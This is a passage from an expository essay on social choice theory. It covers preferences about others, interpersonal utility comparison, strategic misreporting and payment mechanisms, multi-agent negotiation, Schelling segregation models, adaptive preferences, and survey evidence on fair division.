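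Others have questioned whether such preferences should count. In 1975 Julian Blau showed how to identify a meddlesome preference from rankings alone. Ana would rather nobody read than read herself, and would rather read herself than have Ben read, so she minds Ben's reading more than her own. By the same test, Ben cares more about whether Ana reads than about whether he does. With two people, the paradox arises only if both are meddlesome.

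Sen's own proposal, from 1976, was to let people decide which of their preferences should count. Ana may wish that Ben wouldn't read the book and still think her wish shouldn't influence what he reads. If she takes that view, society need not follow the preference she shares with Ben. Sen showed that one such person is enough to prevent the contradiction. This seems better than excluding all preferences about others, which would also exclude two parents' wish to buy their child a toy. But it only works if somebody is willing to set aside a preference of their own, and in Sen's example neither person has to be.

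### Separate domains

Participants in online forums have proposed ways to keep such preferences out of a joint decision without putting people in separate societies. One proposal is to divide the world into smaller projects, each with its own stakeholders, instead of looking for the best state of the whole world. People combine their preferences only when building something together. If Ana wants to keep an elephant at home, she has to be able to afford it, but her neighbours' opinions of elephants don't count.

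An opponent in the discussion asked what would happen if the owner tortured the elephant. A rule that counted everyone's preferences about everything could charge the owner for the distress this caused other people, whereas a strict boundary around the home would allow the torture. A boundary thus has the same effect as giving everyone outside it a welfare weight of zero. Ana and Ben may well disagree about where the boundaries should go. If his trumpet keeps her awake, he may claim the playing as part of his domain, and she may claim her sleep as part of hers.

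Another proposal has two stages. In the first, each person bargains as if their preferences about other people's experiences were already fully satisfied, so those preferences have no effect. The result becomes the disagreement point for a second round of bargaining, in which all preferences count.

To apply this to Sen's example, suppose there are now two copies of the book. Ana loses 1 if she reads it and 2 if Ben does, while Ben gains 1 if he reads it and 2 if Ana does. In the first round, Ana imagines that Ben isn't reading, whatever she does, so she prefers not to read. Ben imagines that Ana is reading, whatever he does, and prefers to read too. So only Ben reads, which gives Ana −2 and Ben 1 once we count all their preferences. In the second round, both gain 1 if Ana reads instead of Ben. Ana is worse off than at the disagreement point if both read, and Ben is worse off if neither reads.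 Nash's rule therefore selects the trade that Gibbard suggested.

Under this procedure, Ana can't stop Ben from reading just by hating the idea, but she can offer him something in return for not reading. The first round requires us to separate her experiences from his. That is easy with books, but if Ana wants to be married to Ben, her experiences in the marriage partly determine his. The second round can reward Ben for wanting things that upset Ana. If they can also trade money, the more she minds his reading, the more he can charge her for stopping, even if he has only pretended to like the book.

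## Can utilities be compared and honestly reported?

Ben can profit from pretending to like the book because nobody can check his numbers. Adding utilities is a problem even when everyone is honest, because a choice of scale can hide a choice about whose utility counts. If we triple Ana's column in the table of four arrangements, her preferences stay the same, including those over gambles, but the totals become 34 for P, 25 for R, 24 for S and 23 for Q. A society that adds utilities would therefore move from Q, which Ana likes least, to P, which she likes most.

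The positions disagree here because they require different information about utilities. A utilitarian has to know how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Someone who applies maximin to utilities has to know who is worst off, and tripling Ana's column affects that result too, since S then ties with R. Nash's rule and the no-envy test give the same results after the tripling. Buchanan would say that the totals were meaningless even before it.

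### Which comparisons each rule needs

Sen asked which changes to the scales of people's utilities should leave the social ranking unchanged. If we can't compare people's utilities at all, stretching Ana's scale should make no difference. The more we can compare, the fewer such changes must leave the ranking unchanged. The table shows which rules meet this requirement and also handle every possible set of utilities, respect unanimity, and rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two.

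| What we can compare between people | Changes of scale that must not matter | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shifting and stretching each person's numbers separately | Dictatorship |
| Gains and losses | Shifting each person's numbers separately, stretching everyone's equally | Sums with fixed weights |
| Levels | Any change that keeps everyone's numbers in the same overall order | Maximin, and other rules that follow one person or position |
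| Gains and levels | Shifting and stretching everyone's numbers equally | Sums, maximin and some mixtures of the two |
| Ratios from a fixed zero | Stretching everyone's numbers equally | All of these, and others such as sums of square roots |

Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utility without comparisons between people offers no escape from Arrow's theorem. Cardinal utilities contain more information than the rankings Arrow used. But the extra information is the relative sizes of gaps, which only mean something when there are at least three options. For Ana, the gap between P and R is five times the gap between R and S. When society ranks P against R, however, Arrow's independence condition lets it use only her 10 and her 5. An equally good scale would make those numbers 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0, so society can learn only that she prefers P. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective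 Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) states formally that a rule that meets the independence condition and ignores separate shifts and stretches of each person's scale can use only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it.

Nash's rule avoids dictatorship without comparing people's utilities because it violates this independence condition. It measures everyone's gains from a third outcome, the disagreement point. The Borda rule, which gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking, also makes the comparison of two options depend on others. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, interprets it as the best guess of a utilitarian who knows only the rankings. With no evidence about which steps in a ranking are large, the utilitarian treats them all as equal.

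If we can compare people's gains in utility but not their levels, and people's names make no difference, only the sum of utilities can matter. Suppose one option gives Ana 2 and Ben 8, while another gives Ana 4 and Ben 6. Since levels can't be compared, we may subtract 2 from both of Ana's numbers and 6 from both of Ben's. The options are now worth (0, 2) and (2, 0). They differ only in who gets the 2, so society must be indifferent between them. Repeating this procedure shows that any two options with the same total are equally good. If names do matter, the sum can give different people's utilities different weights.

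If we can compare levels but not gains, the same example leads to a different rule. We can now replace 2, 4, 6 and 8 with any numbers in the same order, such as 2, 4, 6 and 1,000, so nobody can say whether Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss. Society can decide between them only by who is worse off. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that, if people who are indifferent have no influence, society must either always favour the worse-off person in such conflicts or always favour the better-off one. If we rule out the second option, we get *leximin*, which is maximin with ties broken by comparing the next-worst-off person, and so on.

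D'Aspremont and Gevers think that, once we allow any comparisons of utility between people, the only natural assumption is that we can compare both gains and levels. On that assumption, both utilitarianism and maximin are available, so choosing between them requires an argument about something other than what we can measure.

To tell whether a move raises total utility, we also need more than a ranking of people's gains and losses from that move. In a move from R to Q, Ben gains 5, Ana loses 2 and Chloe loses 1. If we knew only that Ben's gain was the largest change, the two losses together might still outweigh it. Roberts proves that a rule with only this information can add up the utilities of just two people and must ignore everyone else's. Comparisons with other options can help. Ben's gain from R to a third option, S, is 2, which equals Ana's loss. His remaining gain, from S to Q, is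 larger than Chloe's loss, so the total must rise.

Even if we can compare both gains and levels, we still don't have a zero. The egalitarian who added square roots preferred utilities of 64 and 25 to utilities of 81 and 9. If the zero is arbitrary, adding 1,000 to every number should make no difference, but it narrowly reverses that preference. This egalitarian therefore needs a fixed zero, such as a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Roberts points out that without one, society's concern about inequality can't grow as inequality grows. If it considers 10 each exactly as good as 8 and 14, it must also consider 10 each as good as 6 and 18.

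Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, disputes this kind of inference. Because units are arbitrary, we should ignore a mere change of unit, but it doesn't follow that we should rank options the same way when everyone is really twice as well off. If Nebel is right, the restrictions in the table are partly moral assumptions, and someone can reject them while accepting that utility has no natural unit.

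Even rough comparisons can be useful. In Sen's example, the emperor Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Sen proposed ranking two options only when every plausible choice of units gives the same answer. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, Q has the highest total as long as nobody's unit counts for more than 1.4 times as much as anyone else's. If one person's unit might count for twice as much as another's, no option has the highest total under every plausible choice of units, and we can say only that S is at least as good as R.

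### Whether choices among gambles measure well-being

Harsanyi's theorem adds utilities inferred from people's choices among gambles. Sen objected that these numbers may not measure well-being, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Suppose each person's well-being is the square of their number in the table, and all three are cautious, so their choices among gambles follow the square root of their well-being. Total well-being is then 108 under P and 90 under S. A society that adds the numbers in the table, however, ranks S above P, by 16 to 14. Although it may call itself utilitarian, it is adding square roots of well-being, as the egalitarian did.

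Weymark added that even writing social utility as a sum depends on a convention. We could represent the same preferences by the squares of the usual numbers, but then social utility would not be a plain sum of individual utilities.

Greaves (2016) replies in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* that the critics assume "well-being" already had an exact numerical meaning. Before decision theory, she suggests, people could say that one life was better than another, but "how much better" had several possible meanings. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant.

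Greaves calls the critique of Harsanyi a "semantic storm in a teacup". On her view, he made a vague word precise and then showed that a weighted form of utilitarianism follows from his premises. She accepts the separate objection that his theorem doesn't establish equal weights.

Greaves also challenges the critics to find another scale. A hedonist could count the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, or measure whatever produces happiness in the brain, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. But many steps might make little difference to how good a life is, and nobody knows whether the brain provides a suitable quantity. Another method would add up separate contributions from health, housing, education and so on, but it works only if they are independent. That seems unlikely, since a garden is worth less to someone too ill to go outside.

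Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi differently, by treating well-being as a definite quantity from the start. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. They assume that her ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and respects people's unanimous preferences. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of people's expected-utility numbers must then rank the risk-free outcomes in the same order as total well-being. If the possible outcomes are varied enough, this is possible only if each person's expected-utility numbers are their well-being measured on another scale.

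A utilitarian who accepts these assumptions therefore can't hold that well-being is the square of utility. But a critic can deny that she should accept them. If people's caution about gambles doesn't reflect their well-being, she may have good reason not to follow their preferences about gambles even when they all agree. Greaves objects to the critic that introducing a symbol for well-being doesn't tell us what it measures.

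Greaves seems right that Harsanyi need not have confused two quantities. But her defence leaves open the moral question of whether Chloe's attitude to gambles should determine how much her losses count. Someone who thinks it shouldn't can say so without using the word "well-being".

### Ways of finding a common scale

Arrow saw no sense in adding different people's utilities, but in the 1963 edition of his book he discussed a comparison that people have long made, such as judging that it is better to be Ana under R than Ben under P. He called this *extended sympathy*. Such judgements rank people's positions, taking their tastes and abilities into account, so they can supply the levels that maximin needs.

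But different people may rank the positions differently. Ana may think her own life under Q would be worse than Chloe's under P, while Chloe thinks the opposite. If we adopt Ana's ranking, the comparison reflects only her judgment. If we try to merge all three rankings, we face Arrow's problem again, and versions of his dictatorship result apply.

Another approach rescales each person's utilities by a fixed formula. *Range normalisation* gives everyone's worst option 0 and their best option 1. The totals for the four arrangements are then 1.77 for S, 1.67 for Q, 1.66 for R and 1 for P, so S wins. This resembles giving everyone one vote, since nobody counts for more just because their numbers are larger.

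But people may not have equal amounts at stake. Chloe's original numbers run only from 2 to 5, so the formula gives each of her units more than twice the weight of Ana's or Ben's. If the original numbers were comparable, the formula gives her too much influence. In a vote on what colour to paint a shared door, someone who mildly prefers blue would count as much as a neighbour who is allergic to the blue paint. Removing an option that nobody would choose can also change the result, as with Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Without P, Ana's range shrinks and R wins instead of S.

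*Variance normalisation* divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, to take account of all the options instead of just the best and worst. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for it in 2013, and William MacAskill has defended it for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. If the four arrangements are equally likely, S wins again, with 7.97 to Q's 7.81.

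To calculate a standard deviation, however, we must decide how likely each option is. If P has a probability of 1 per cent and the other three are equally likely, R wins. Ana would like people to think P is very unlikely, because that shrinks the spread of her utilities and gives more weight to her preferences among the other options. Like equalising the range, equalising the spread relies on the debatable idea that everyone has the same amount at stake.

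Observable facts may be a better basis for comparison. Roberts describes a method that converts each person's situation into an income. If Ana has €40,000 and poor health, and would be just as well off with €25,000 and good health, her figure is €25,000. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it assumes that two healthy people with the same income are equally well off. We can't confirm that from their preferences, and Roberts acknowledges that the method involves some conjecture.

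### Reasons to misreport

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe score each arrangement from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. If they report the numbers in the original table, Q wins with 17. But if Ana reports 10 for P and R and 0 for Q and S, R wins with 20, and she gets a utility of 5 instead of 3.

She can gain influence without misrepresenting her preferences. If she gives P 10, Q 0, R 2.9 and S 1.4, her scores represent her preferences over gambles as well as the original numbers did, apart from rounding, but P and Q now tie at 14. Asking people to report their utilities honestly is therefore imprecise until someone fixes the scale.

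Ben can respond to Ana's exaggeration by giving 10 to Q and S and 0 to P and R. If Chloe gives 10 to R and S, her joint favourites, and 0 to the others, R and S tie with 20 points each. If a coin toss breaks the tie, nobody can do better by changing only their own scores. But the group loses either 1 or 2 units of total utility compared with Q, by the original numbers.

Rescaling the scores doesn't prevent this. Under range normalisation, Ana can change the winner from S to R by pretending to like R as much as P. Variance normalisation discourages exaggeration somewhat, because extreme scores increase the standard deviation her scores are divided by. Its supporters claim that it can make honest reporting the best strategy if everyone agrees how likely each outcome is. But Ana can still manipulate the result if she knows what the others will report. With equal probabilities, she can make R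 win instead of S by scoring P, Q, R and S at 10, 0, 10 and 0.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that misreporting is a general problem. Suppose a rule chooses one winner for every possible set of reported rankings, without using chance, and at least three options can win. Unless the rule always chooses the same person's favourite among those options, someone will in some case get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers scores and other kinds of ballot.

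The theorem doesn't show that people often misreport. To gain by misreporting, Ana needs a good idea of what the others will report, and in a large electorate her scores would rarely change the result. A group can also remove any reason to misreport by drawing one name at random and adopting that person's favourite, but this method would never select a compromise that was everybody's second choice.

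### Making honesty pay

The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences at all. If we know more about their preferences, honest reporting may be possible. For example, the three residents want 10, 20 and 60 police officers. If the town averages their answers, Chloe can get the 60 she wants by asking for 150. If the town instead adopts the middle answer, asking for more than 60 makes no difference, and asking for fewer than 20 could only move the result further from what she wants. The same reasoning applies to Ana and Ben.

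This works whenever preferences are single-peaked along an order that everyone knows in advance, because people who move their answer past the middle only make the result worse for themselves. But the middle answer doesn't reflect how much people care. The town would hire 20 officers even if having so few put Chloe in serious danger and Ana and Ben would barely notice the cost of 60.

A group can use payments to take account of how much people care. In a method based on work by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, the group chooses the option with the highest total reported value, and each person pays for any loss their report causes the others. Suppose the original table shows what each arrangement is worth to each person in euros. If everyone reports honestly, Q wins. Without Ben's report, the group would have chosen P, which is worth €12 to Ana and Chloe together. Q is worth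 €7 to them, so Ben pays the €5 difference. Ana and Chloe pay nothing, because leaving out either of their reports wouldn't change the result.

If Ana exaggerates so that R wins, the outcome's value to the other two falls from €14 to €10, so she has to pay €4. R is worth €5 to her, which leaves her with €1 instead of the €3 she would have had by reporting honestly. More generally, the payment makes her cover the loss she causes the others, so she does best when the group chooses the option with the highest true total.

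This protects the group only against people who misreport on their own. If Ana and Chloe both claim that R is worth €100 to them, R wins and neither pays anything, because R would still win if either report were removed. They get €5 each, instead of €3 and €4. The group also can't just return Ben's €5 to the three of them, because if refunds depend on what people report, they have a new reason to misreport. In general, no version of the method can always choose the option with the highest total, keep everyone honest and have no money left over.

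Using euros also brings back the problem of scale. Suppose Ana becomes rich enough to pay three times as much for everything. Her values are now €30 for P, €9 for Q, €15 for R and €12 for S, and she can report them honestly. P wins with a total of €34. Ana pays €10 for the loss she causes, but Ben and Chloe live under the arrangement they like least and may receive none of that money.

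## Does satisfying each agent's preferences make an arrangement fair?

A group that can neither compare its members' utilities nor trust their reports could instead ask each member separately whether they would change anything that is open to them, which is an easier question. If everyone says no, the arrangement has *local satisfaction*, meaning that each agent has no complaint or no better move when it considers only its own position and the moves open to it.

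There is a strong case for calling such an arrangement fair. The test needs no welfare weights or common scale. An outsider who still objects has to explain on whose behalf he is objecting. Ana, Ben and Chloe would each leave things as they are, so he seems to be judging their society by his own utility function, although they know their lives far better than he does.

The weak point is the phrase "open to them". The changes people can make depend on what they own and on whether others will act at the same time, and the changes they want may depend on what they have learned to expect.

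### When no deal takes place

Suppose Ana owns a house worth 6 to her and 9 to Ben, who has only 2 to pay. Ana won't sell for less than 6, so she keeps it. This is a *local optimum*, because no deal they could make would benefit both. If we can compare their utilities, a society that adds them up would reach its *global optimum* by giving Ben the house, which would raise the total by 3.

If Ben had 10 to spend, he could pay 7.5 for the house and each of them would gain 1.5. If he had owned it from the start, he would have kept it, because Ana would not pay the 9 he would want. Trade can therefore end with either of them in the house, depending on what each owned at the start. As with Negishi's weights for markets, people's influence on the outcome depends on what they own.

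In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) worked out which kinds of deal let agents keep trading until they reach a socially optimal allocation. Their agents are software programs that trade indivisible items, but the proofs apply to any agents who assign a utility to each bundle of items. A deal can move any number of items between any number of agents.

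Suppose agents can pay each other and accept a deal only if every participant gains. Payments can make a deal acceptable exactly when it raises total utility. The payments cancel out, so if every participant gains, the total has risen. Conversely, if the total rises, the participants can share the increase equally, as Ana and Ben do at a price of 7.5. Any sequence of such deals must end at the highest possible total, because there are only finitely many ways to distribute the items, and whenever a higher total is possible, some acceptable deal leads to it.

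The theorem assumes that nobody runs out of money, but Ben has. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem determines only who ends up with the house. Ben pays 7.5 if Ana owns it at the start and nothing if he does, so what each of them starts with still matters a great deal to both.

If agents can't pay each other, they may still accept Pareto improvements. Endriss and colleagues prove that these always lead to a Pareto optimal allocation, but that allocation may not have the highest total utility. For example, leaving Ana in the house is Pareto optimal.

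To make the worst-off agent as well off as possible, agents have to make deals the researchers call *equitable*, in which the worst-off participant afterwards has more than the worst-off participant had before. Suppose Ana has 3 and Ben has 7, and that swapping their items would give Ana 12 and Ben 5. The swap is equitable because the lower utility rises from 3 to 5. Any sequence of equitable deals ends with the worst-off agent as well off as possible. But Ben loses 2 in the swap, so he will refuse it unless he cares about fairness or Ana pays him. They also have to compare their utilities to know that the deal is equitable, which the local test was supposed to avoid.

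Even if agents will accept the right deals, those deals may be hard to find. Suppose Ana owns a table and some chairs. The table alone is worth 2 to her, the chairs alone are worth 3, and the set is worth 7. For Ben, either item alone is worth 3 and the set is worth 8. Ana would lose 4 by selling just the table and 5 by selling just the chairs, but either purchase would be worth only 3 to Ben. No price for a single item suits both of them, although she could sell him the set for 7.5.

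Endriss and colleagues show that for any deal, however many agents and items it involves, there are utilities and starting holdings from which the agents can't reach the best allocation without that exact deal. The only exceptions are deals that consist of two unconnected deals between separate groups. The result holds whether "best" means the highest total utility, Pareto optimality or the highest utility for the worst-off agent, and even if each agent only sorts bundles into good and bad. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, agents with enough money can reach the highest total by trading one item at a time, but they may still need a deal that involves everyone at once to do the best they can for the worst-off agent.

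When people stop trading, they may still have something to gain from each other. They may be short of money, or they may not have found a deal complicated enough to benefit them all.

### When everyone chooses their own neighbourhood

A deal at least needs the consent of those who take part, but people who move house change their neighbours' surroundings without asking them. Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) uses simple models to study the effects of such choices.

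In one model, 70 people, half of them stars and half zeros, stand in a line in random order. Each wants at least four of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of their own kind, and at the start 26 people don't have this. They take turns from left to right. Anyone still discontented when their turn comes squeezes in at the nearest point where half their neighbours will be like them. Nobody tries to predict what the others will do.

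Each move changes the neighbourhoods that the person leaves and enters, which makes some people content and others discontented. After one round, eight people are newly discontented. After another, everyone is content, but the line is now six solid blocks of 6 to 16 people. On average, 81 per cent of a person's neighbours are of their own kind, although nobody asked for more than half, and 30 people have no neighbours of the other kind.

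Schelling got a similar result with 138 people, each a star or a zero, on a board of 208 squares. A person's neighbours are those on the eight surrounding squares, and people again want at least half their neighbours to be like them. At first, 46 per cent of the stars' neighbours are stars, 53 per cent of the zeros' neighbours are zeros, and 43 people want to move. When the moving stops, those percentages have risen to about 80 and 83. Moving people in a different order produces a different but also segregated map.

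A line in which stars and zeros alternated would also have satisfied everybody. The residents of either line would all say no if we asked whether they wanted to move, so we can't use their answers to judge which line is better. We also can't infer from the blocks that people wanted to live apart, because according to *Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* (2020), a random starting arrangement can become segregated even if people want only about a third of their neighbours to be like them.

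Complete segregation tends to last. Someone who would happily live in a neighbourhood where a quarter of the people were like them still won't be the first to move into one where nobody is. A group could move together, but no individual has a reason to move alone.

In a simulation from *Segregation with Social Linkages* (2020), segregation and total welfare rise together once people want at least half their neighbours to be like them. When they want more than about 70 per cent, segregation is almost complete. Welfare in this simulation depends only on whether people have enough neighbours of their own kind, so losing contact with the other group can't reduce it. If these are the only preferences that count, it is hard to say what is wrong with this outcome, because nobody in the segregated city has lost anything.

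The result is plainly bad if people prefer mixed surroundings. *Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) models a city with enough people to fill half its homes, where everyone likes a half-full block best. In one version, living in a half-full block gives a utility of 1, a full block gives 0.5, and an almost empty one gives almost nothing. If people spread out evenly, everyone gets 1. But in an example with 36 blocks, people who move only for their own benefit end up in 20 blocks that are about 90 per cent full, where each gets about 0.6.

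The even spread breaks down because people occasionally move to a slightly worse block. When somebody leaves a half-full block, the others there become a little worse off and more likely to leave, until the block is empty. Nobody then wants to be the first to return. Spreading out again would be a Pareto improvement, since everyone's utility would rise from 0.6 to 1, but it would require people to move together. Grauwin and colleagues found the same contrast between segregated and mixed cities in simulations with two groups.

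Local satisfaction therefore doesn't guarantee efficiency, let alone fairness. In this version of the model, the even spread lasts if people weigh their effect on others at least half as heavily as their own gain. Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018) found in *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* that a tiny proportion of altruists, who move to raise total utility, could also greatly improve the result.

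People can also be stuck without being content. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) describes two stable placements of the same people, one in which everybody is content and another in which every member of the larger group is discontented. If people can only swap homes, somebody who wants to leave needs to find someone who wants to take their place. Asking people only whether they had a better move would therefore not distinguish the two placements.

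Removing options can help everyone. If one group is small, its members may have to travel a long way to find enough people like themselves. In his model, Schelling limited how far they could go, and had those who found no satisfactory place within the limit settle for one where three of their eight neighbours were like them. They then gathered in smaller clusters nearby, and everybody got the neighbourhood they wanted after a shorter journey than they would have made without the limit.

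These models don't explain how American cities became segregated. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises the model but says it has nothing to do with the origins of that segregation. Schelling himself set aside organised discrimination and differences in income, and thought both might deserve more attention than the process he studied, because they raise questions of civil rights and social equity. Answering those questions requires information that the models leave out. If everyone in the crowded city gets 0.6, the outcome is inefficient, but nobody is worse off than anybody else. If one group's neighbourhoods also had the only good schools, the other group would have a complaint about fairness, even if none of its members wanted to move.

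### Preferences that have adapted to the options

So far we have taken people's preferences as given. Suppose Chloe has lived under P for so long that she has stopped hoping for anything else, and she now rates it at 6 instead of 2. She prefers it to the other three arrangements and would vote against leaving. The total for P rises from 14 to 18, overtaking Q's 17. A society that adds utilities would now have a reason to keep Chloe under P because she has resigned herself to it.

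The social theorist Jon Elster called such preferences *adaptive* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if their lack of options has shaped those wants. He objected to changes like the fox's, which happen to someone because an option is out of reach. He did not object when people learn from experience that they dislike grapes, or deliberately train themselves to want less.

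Sen made a related argument about poverty. People who have been deprived all their lives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they have no realistic hope of getting. If we judge their situation by how satisfied they are, it will look much better than it is. Sen therefore proposed judging it by what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read or get enough to eat.

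Chloe may only be reporting more contentment, in which case her new rating of 6 is a poor measure of how well her life is going. But she may really be happier, as people sometimes are when they come to terms with a serious illness. Her life has then improved, and it would be wrong to dismiss that. Even so, her happiness doesn't show that she got a fair share, because Ana could have treated her just as badly if Chloe had stayed miserable.

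Expensive tastes raise the opposite problem. Suppose Ana and Ben share €90 and each gets one unit of satisfaction per euro, so equal satisfaction requires €45 each. Ben then cultivates a love of fine wine, and each euro now gives him only half a unit. To make them equally satisfied, we would have to give him €60 and Ana €30, so she would lose €15 because he had changed his tastes.

Dworkin used cases like this in 1981 to argue that a fair society should give people equal resources and let them decide what to do with them. Ben can still drink fine wine, but he has to pay for it out of his own €45. This seems harsh if Ben gets less from each euro because he is ill, but Dworkin treated disabilities separately and let people claim compensation for them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we should ask instead whether Ben could have avoided becoming so hard to satisfy. If he grew up with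 his expensive taste and can't get rid of it, it may be as much bad luck as an illness is.

People's views on this may depend on their income. *Social Preferences of Different Income Groups*, the registration of a planned experiment, mentions tentative evidence from an earlier study that people with below-average incomes treat inequality due to tastes much like inequality due to luck, while people with above-average incomes treat it more like inequality due to merit. The earlier study had too few participants to establish this.

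Ignoring people's stated preferences is dangerous. If Ben tells Chloe that she doesn't really like P and then votes for Q on her behalf, he has replaced her utility function with one he finds more convenient. He could always justify this by pointing to her upbringing, since everyone's past shapes their preferences, but his love of Q may be just as much a product of his.

This is a good argument against deciding for Chloe, but it doesn't show that her share is fair. Ben can think she deserves better and still leave the choice to her. He can also help her try an alternative, for example by arranging for all three to live under R for a year, with the option of going back. If she still prefers P afterwards, he has less reason to think she was just making the best of it. A year may not be long enough to undo a lifetime's habits, but it would provide better evidence than her contentment when P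 was all she knew. The evidence is especially suspect when someone who benefits from P, like Ana, also controls Chloe's other options.

### The same numbers with different meanings

Even if nobody's preferences have adapted, we may need to know what the utilities measure before we can divide things fairly. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people for the most just way to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. Each respondent saw only one of several versions of the question.

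In the nutrition version, doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men care only about getting as much of the vitamin as possible.

In the taste version, Jones will pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. They are in the same tax bracket, so the difference in what they'll pay shouldn't simply reflect how rich they are.

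In the belief version, nobody knows how much of the vitamin the fruits contain. Jones believes a grapefruit has 100 milligrams and an avocado none, and Smith believes each fruit has 50.

In all three versions, the two men's utility functions are the same. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division:

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Nutrition (163 people) | Taste (122 people) | Belief (145 people) |
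|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 2 | 35 | 7 |

If Jones gets eight grapefruit, each man receives 800 milligrams of the vitamin, which is also the maximin division. The division in the last row has the highest total utility. Only 2 per cent of respondents chose it when the numbers stood for nutrition, but it was the most popular choice when the numbers stood for taste.

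Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's figure from 50 to 20. In the nutrition version, 82 per cent of 146 people again chose the division that gave both men the same amount of the vitamin, which now meant four grapefruit for Jones and the other eight, plus all the avocados, for Smith. In the taste version, only 6 per cent of 102 people chose that division, and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. So most people would compensate Smith for a poor metabolism, but few would do so for his liking fruit less.

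This generosity had limits. When Smith's body got only 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit, giving both men equal amounts of the vitamin left Jones with two grapefruit. Only 38 per cent of 52 people chose this, although it was still the most popular answer. Another 27 per cent gave each man six grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

In the belief version, about a third of respondents split everything equally. Both men would prefer another division, such as nine grapefruit for Jones and the rest of the fruit for Smith. By their own beliefs, this would raise Jones's vitamin intake from 600 to 900 milligrams and Smith's from 600 to 750. Keeping the equal split against their wishes looks like coercion. But Jones believes that the change would cut Smith's intake from 600 to 300, and Smith believes that it would cut Jones's from 600 to 450. If each cared about the other, both might refuse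 it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel ask whether Jones really has a duty to protect Smith from beliefs that only Jones considers absurd.

To avoid this complication, they asked 62 people about two brothers who inherit $1,000 and will never learn what the other received. One is convinced the estate is worth $1,200, and the other that it is worth $800. Slightly more than half the respondents gave each brother $500. The rest gave the first $600 and the second $400, so that each would think he had received half.

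Another version makes trouble for any rule that uses only utilities. Jones now needs a vitamin found in grapefruit, but can absorb it only with the help of another vitamin, found in avocados. Smith needs only the avocado vitamin. The possible combinations of benefits for the two men are exactly the same as in the original nutrition version, so adding utilities, maximin and Nash's rule must each give the men the same benefits as before. The respondents did not. Of 110 people, 37 per cent chose 800 milligrams for each man, compared with 82 per cent in the original version, and 38 per cent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, compared with 2 per cent. (The researchers accidentally left out one of the five options, but only 8 per cent had chosen it originally.)

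The new favourite division gives Jones all the grapefruit, which are useless to Smith, and six avocados to each man. It may have seemed fair because it splits equally the only fruit both can use. If so, people were considering how the fruit was divided as well as how much each man benefited, much as the no-envy test compares shares instead of levels of utility.

Most respondents were young applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who answered the question at the end of their entrance examination. They may have treated it as a puzzle with a correct answer, although people who answered similar questions at lectures gave much the same responses. In the belief version, more than half of 44 economists and economics students, who had several weeks to think about it, also gave Jones eight grapefruit.

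The questions were also hypothetical, so people had nothing to lose by being generous. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested whether this matters by comparing a hypothetical survey with choices that could determine a real person's monthly earnings, from $500 to $5,700. The results were nearly identical. This supports using hypothetical questions, though a result about earnings may not apply to dividing fruit.

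Later surveys have applied the method to other cases. In a follow-up, *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, Bar-Hillel and Yaari varied the recipients' needs, tastes and beliefs one at a time and found no simple general rule that fitted the answers. In *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice* (1989), Schokkaert and Overlaet asked about people who produce something together. Respondents mostly saw differences in effort as the main justification for differences in income, but disagreed about innate ability.

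The popular answer may still be wrong. A utilitarian could reply that the respondents should have maximised the total but were distracted by irrelevant details. She would then have to explain why Smith's metabolism is irrelevant. She couldn't do so just by pointing out that the numbers are the same in each version, because that assumes only the numbers matter.

The distinction between needs and tastes is also hard to use because it is often unclear. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention Dworkin's example of a sculptor who works with very expensive materials, which might be called a need, a taste, or a requirement of productive work. Beliefs can also look like tastes. If Jones and Smith would each pay a cent for every milligram of the vitamin, their different beliefs lead them to offer the same prices as in the taste version.

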